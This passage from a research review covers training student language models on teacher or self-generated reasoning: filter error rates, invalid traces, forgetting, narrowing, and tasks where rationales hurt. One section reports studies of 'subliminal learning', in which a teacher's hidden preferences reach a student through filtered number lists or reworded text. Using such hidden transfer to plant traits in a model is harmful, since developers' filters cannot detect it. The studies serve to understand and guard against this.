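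Shen and colleagues also used open teachers whose real traces were available for comparison. On several tests, students trained on the approximate reasoning matched or outperformed students trained on the real traces. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't mean the approximations recovered what the teacher had written. A Qwen model produced the approximations and the student was also a Qwen model, so some of the benefit could come from the approximations suiting the student better. Each score also comes from a single run.

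### Open-weight teachers

Developers can avoid most of these restrictions by using a teacher whose weights are public. The DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiMo families all show their full reasoning, according to Shen and colleagues. A developer who runs such a model can also read its token probabilities, which standard on-policy distillation needs, and can keep using the same version throughout a project. The licence still matters, but many developers openly rely on such models. CNAS cites the Allen Institute for AI as an example, which used distillation to develop its open model Olmo 3.

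Most of the experiments with reasoning-model teachers described so far used open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and several sizes of Qwen3. These teachers produced large gains, and the strongest model was often not the best teacher. A developer without access to a closed model's reasoning therefore probably loses less than the model's lead on benchmarks would suggest. The loss is greatest on problems that only the closed model can solve, because an open-weight teacher can't produce correct rationales for them.

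## Errors, forgetting and inherited traits

A student model can do well on its developer's target test and still have learned bad reasoning, lost older skills or picked up an unintended habit. How often this happens depends partly on who wrote the rationales.

### How many flawed rationales pass the filter

Suppose a model answers questions with five options. It reasons soundly on 40% of them and guesses on the rest. One guess in five is right, which adds another 12% of the questions. The answer filter therefore keeps rationales for 52% of the questions, and 23% of those rationales are unsound (12 out of 52). If the model reasons soundly on a share s of the questions, and each has m options, then

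$$\text{unsound share of kept rationales}=\frac{(1-s)/m}{s+(1-s)/m}$$

| Questions with sound reasoning | Yes or no | Five options | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 43% | 23% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 82% | 64% | 0.9% |

Self-generated rationales from a weak student are the least reliable, especially on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. A strong teacher has a large advantage on these questions but almost none on contest problems with numerical answers.

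Extra attempts make the problem worse. If the 40% model gets five attempts at each question and the developer keeps one correct attempt, the training set will also include 67% of the questions the model can only guess at, and half of the kept rationales will be unsound.

An author who already knows the answer can pass a filter that checks only the final answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. This applies to a model with a hint in its prompt and to the crowd workers who wrote CoS-E. *ReGenesis* (Peng, Xia and colleagues, 2024) tested how much harm hints do by giving Mistral-7B the right answer to every GSM8K training problem. The student trained on the resulting solutions scored 75.7% when the model saw the answer only while planning them, and 73.7% when it also saw the answer while writing them, a difference of about 26 test problems.

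The formula assumes that unsound reasoning is no better than a blind guess. In mathematics it can be much better, because a solution with one wrong step may still get most of the calculation right.

### Right answers from invalid steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured this on artificial word problems whose every quantity and dependency is known, so that a program can check each step of a solution. They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid solutions, and then tested it on longer ones:

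| Operations | Right answers, out of 4,096 | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the model's right answers had invalid traces, and these made up 18% of all its outputs. In just over half of those 750 traces, the text was well formed and the arithmetic correct, so the error showed only when the trace was compared with the problem. For example, a solution might add the number of manatees in a marsh instead of the number of salivary glands in a manatee, and still get the right total because both numbers are 21.

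Luck explains only some of the right answers that came with invalid traces. Calculations in these problems wrap around at 23, so zero comes up often, and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time. Of the 2,470 outputs with a wrong answer, an invalid trace or both, 30% had the right answer. Many of the invalid traces were probably close to valid ones.

The results point to a risk in self-training, which tries to extend a student to problems slightly harder than those it has mastered. This model's accepted solutions were least reliable on such problems, even though it had never trained on a flawed solution. A teacher that finds the same problems easy should produce fewer invalid traces. However, the model is tiny and the problems are artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

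Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the tokens in part of each training trace. With the first 10% of sentences scrambled, the student was as accurate as one trained on clean traces, though none of the traces it wrote was valid. With 30% scrambled, the student solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for one trained on answers alone. So a partly unreadable trace can still help a student calculate.

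They also found that a student trained on traces from unrelated problems answered 82% of ordinary problems correctly. The unrelated traces contributed nothing, since the student trained on answers alone got 88%. Most of the problems were short enough to solve without any working.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, asked whether a student needs correct traces to give correct answers. They used three sets of questions about short texts. A program wrote each trace in two steps, first naming the type of question and then quoting the relevant facts. For the incorrect traces, it chose the wrong type and the wrong facts but kept the right final answer. The students' accuracies, in percent, were:

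| Student and dataset | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

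Correct traces worked better than incorrect ones in four of the seven cases, including the one with the largest student model. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces do not reliably lead to correct answers. Their student models often gave a right answer after a wrong trace, in up to 71.5% of outputs on bAbI.

But correct traces beat answers alone by more than a point in only one case. These students mostly didn't need the traces, so it is hard to tell from their results how errors would affect a student that did. The experiments on wrong answers and flawed solutions in mathematics are a better guide, and they found that scattered errors do little damage while consistently bad reasoning does a lot.

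Bhambri and colleagues also had 100 people rate the readability of traces, 25 for each of four kinds. Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one student. Yet raters gave those traces 3.3 out of 5 for helping them understand the answer, compared with 4.9 for the program's short, correct traces. Training on a reasoning model's traces may therefore make a student more accurate but harder for a person to check.

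### What the student forgets

Training on a new task can make a model worse at old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets when it learns from its own solutions and when it learns from outside ones. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and software tool use. Some copies learned by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, and the others by fine-tuning on R1's correct solutions for mathematics and GPT-4o's for science.

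A student that has learned more may also have forgotten more, so the researchers trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those with similar scores on the new task. They measured forgetting on six older benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming. The versions trained on their own attempts scored nearly the same on these as before. The fine-tuned versions scored lower after training on each of the three tasks. The drop was sharpest for mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on the older benchmarks. Fine-tuned versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the science task.

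Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in two ways that could explain why it causes less forgetting: the student trains on text it wrote itself, and it also learns from failures. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the two separately on the science questions. A student that trained only on its own correct answers, freshly sampled at each step, forgot as little as one that also learned from its failures. Adding wrong answers to the outside data didn't reduce forgetting. These results contradict a 2025 paper by Lai and colleagues, which attributes the reduced forgetting to learning from failures. They also mean that self-generated rationales protect against forgetting as well as reinforcement learning does, at least while the rationales are freshly sampled.

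The amount of forgetting closely followed how far training had moved the student's behaviour on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a question from the new task, π₀ is the model before training, and π is the model after training. This number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. Developers can measure it without testing the model's earlier skills.

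Suppose a student solves a problem by method A in 30% of its attempts, solves it by method B in 10%, and fails in the rest. After training on its own correct solutions, it might use A 75% of the time and B 25%. The divergence of this new behaviour from the old is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92. A student that copies a teacher who always uses B will also be right every time, but its divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that filtering a model's own samples gives the smallest divergence of any behaviour that is always right. Their proof uses the divergence of new from old, whereas the formula above uses the reverse, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the image classifier.

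Outside text isn't harmful in itself, however. For the image classifier, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original behaviour, and fine-tuning on those caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning did no worse than reinforcement learning. So a teacher whose solutions resemble the student's should do less damage, which gives developers another reason to choose one. R1's traces are a severe test because they look nothing like what a 3-billion-parameter instruction model normally writes.

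### Self-generated rationales outside the training domain

Peng and colleagues tested whether self-training on one dataset helps or harms a model on others. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B-Instruct on each of five datasets and gave each copy six tests outside its training data, covering mathematics, logic, common sense and judging whether one statement follows from another. They report that existing methods such as STaR lowered scores by an average of about 4.6%, while their method, ReGenesis, raised them by 6.1%.

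Their detailed results are kinder to STaR. Averaged over all 30 combinations of training set and test, the accuracies were:

| Training | Average, percent |
|---|---|
| None | 61.5 |
| Answers alone | 50.4 |
| An earlier self-training method, with an answer filter | 58.4 |
| STaR | 62.3 |
| ReGenesis | 67.2 |

STaR made almost no difference on average. The reported loss seems to come mainly from including the students trained on answers alone, which did far worse than the rest. But STaR's results were uneven, and training on GSM8K with it lowered the score on a set of logic problems from 60.8% to 47.4%.

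ReGenesis begins with 25 general pieces of advice, such as breaking a problem into smaller parts. For each question, the student adapts the advice to the task, writes an outline, and writes a solution from it. The usual answer filter follows. Peng and colleagues suggest that other self-generated rationales are too narrow and too alike, and that starting from varied advice corrects this. They didn't measure variety directly, but the student trained on GSM8K did worse on every test when they left out either the adapted advice or the outline.

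These results qualify the case for training on the student's own text. The earlier self-training method in the table also used only the student's solutions, yet the student still lost three points. That method trained on a stored batch for several passes, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' students sampled new solutions at each step. Peng and colleagues didn't train any students on a teacher's rationales, so their experiment can't show whether those would have been worse.

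### How repeated self-training narrows the range of solutions

Filtering doesn't by itself favour one correct method over another. The student in the example above used A three times as often as B, both before and after the filter. The narrowing starts when the developer keeps only a few solutions per problem. If a method accounts for a share p of the correct solutions and the developer keeps n of them at random, the chance that the method disappears from the training set is

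$$(1-p)^n$$

Method B has a share of 25%, so the chance that no kept solution uses it is 75% if the developer keeps one solution, 32% with four and 6% with ten. STaR's greedy decoding is more likely to drop less common methods than a random choice would be, because it always picks the most probable solution.

The losses compound over rounds. If the student reproduces whatever mixture of methods it last trained on, and the developer keeps n correct solutions per problem, the chance that two of the student's correct solutions use different methods is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each round. After five rounds, that chance falls to 24% of its original value if the developer keeps four solutions, and to 59% if the developer keeps ten. Real students carry methods over from one problem to another, which should slow the decline.

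Yue and colleagues measured this narrowing in Qwen2.5-7B. After reinforcement learning, the model's pass@256 on new problems fell by about five points while its pass@1 rose. Reinforcement learning also penalizes failed attempts, so rounds of filtered fine-tuning might narrow a model at a different rate.

Filtering can't restore a solution method that no longer appears in the student's samples. A person or a teacher model can reintroduce it with a single worked solution, and a developer who has neither can go back to samples from the original model.

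### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Teachers can also pass on traits unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for instance, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a student on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the cat.

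Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. According to their theory, if both models start with the same parameters, imitating any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, so the student acquires the trait too. Blank and colleagues found the same limit in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). After training with a Qwen teacher that had a preference for cats, an OLMo student named cats 1.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% before. Preferences for dogs and tigers also showed no clear transfer in either direction.

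Later work has weakened the condition. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models that shared some parts of their history but not others. They counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in a control group did, and by how much it exceeded its own matched control in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Share of trials with clear transfer | Median rise in those trials, in points |
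|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer doesn't require a shared base, but a shared base makes it far more likely and much stronger. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the strongest transfer between different models came after training long enough to damage their general language ability.

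Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow the effect. Nief and colleagues attribute it to low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. They found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning and depended heavily on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

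Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the size of the addition matters. With about 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest possible addition named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named it 3% of the time. But they and Tang and colleagues both found that full fine-tuning also passes on the trait when there are enough different examples, so it reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

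Self-generated rationales meet the shared-base condition by definition. Suppose a model picks up an unwanted habit from a prompt or earlier training, and the developer then uses its solutions to retrain the original base model, as STaR does in every round. Restarting from the base should remove the habit, but training on the solutions may bring it back, and an answer filter can't detect it. A teacher from the student's model family may carry a similar risk if the two share a base. Such teachers often suit the student best, so the developer may have to choose between a better fit and a lower chance of inherited traits.

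A teacher from another model family is safer but can still pass on traits, because rationales contain more than numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers ordinary requests and filters remove every visible reference to its preference. The preference can still reach students from other families, apparently because the wording retains faint traces of it. Human authors share no parameters with the student, so they can pass on a preference only through their wording. If a model expands or rewrites the human solution, the developer has to consider that model's traits as well.

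On-policy distillation doesn't prevent the effect, even though the student writes all the text. Tang and colleagues had a biased teacher score students' continuations of ordinary documents, after removing any that mentioned the animal. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and transfer wasn't consistently stronger between identical models. This is partly because the teacher's probabilities cover every possible next token, including the names of animals that never appear in the text. When the researchers left those names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, though some remained between identical models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which studies misaligned teachers, likewise describes a teacher's full probabilities as carrying more information than its text.

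### Tasks where rationales do not help

For some tasks, it is best to train without rationales. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with 20,000 examples from each, once with answers alone and once with filtered rationales from GPT-3.5 as well. The datasets covered tasks such as mathematics, school science, classifying news stories and spotting paraphrases. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and also helped on two sets of school science questions, but they lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. Rationales from two stronger models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, still lowered accuracy on some tasks.

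The content of the rationales caused the harm. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to the level of training on answers alone. They also read 100 cases in which only the student trained on rationales was wrong. Its reasoning was illogical in 57% of them, missed the point of the question in 18%, and only restated the problem in 23%. One student misclassified a story about a computer company's conference as business news instead of science and technology because its reasoning focused on the company's decisions. When the answer can be recognized at a glance, reasoning doesn't help and adds a chance of error.

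Rationales also made the student's confidence more accurate. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and used the share that agreed as the student's confidence. If nine out of ten agree but such answers are right only half the time, the error in confidence is 0.4. On the four mathematics datasets and the harder science questions, the average error was 0.51 after training on answers alone and 0.06 after training with rationales. Confidence became more accurate on 12 of the 18 datasets, including a few where the student got fewer answers right.

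Self-generated rationales have the same limits. On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, Peng and colleagues' student scored 71.6% after training on answers alone, 70.6% with ReGenesis and 63.8% with STaR. On GSM8K, however, it scored only 15.2% with answers alone, compared with 66.0% with STaR. The ReClor student trained on answers alone also lost about 11 points on the six outside tests. A developer who needs a model for one simple classification task can therefore skip rationales, but the model will probably get worse at other tasks.
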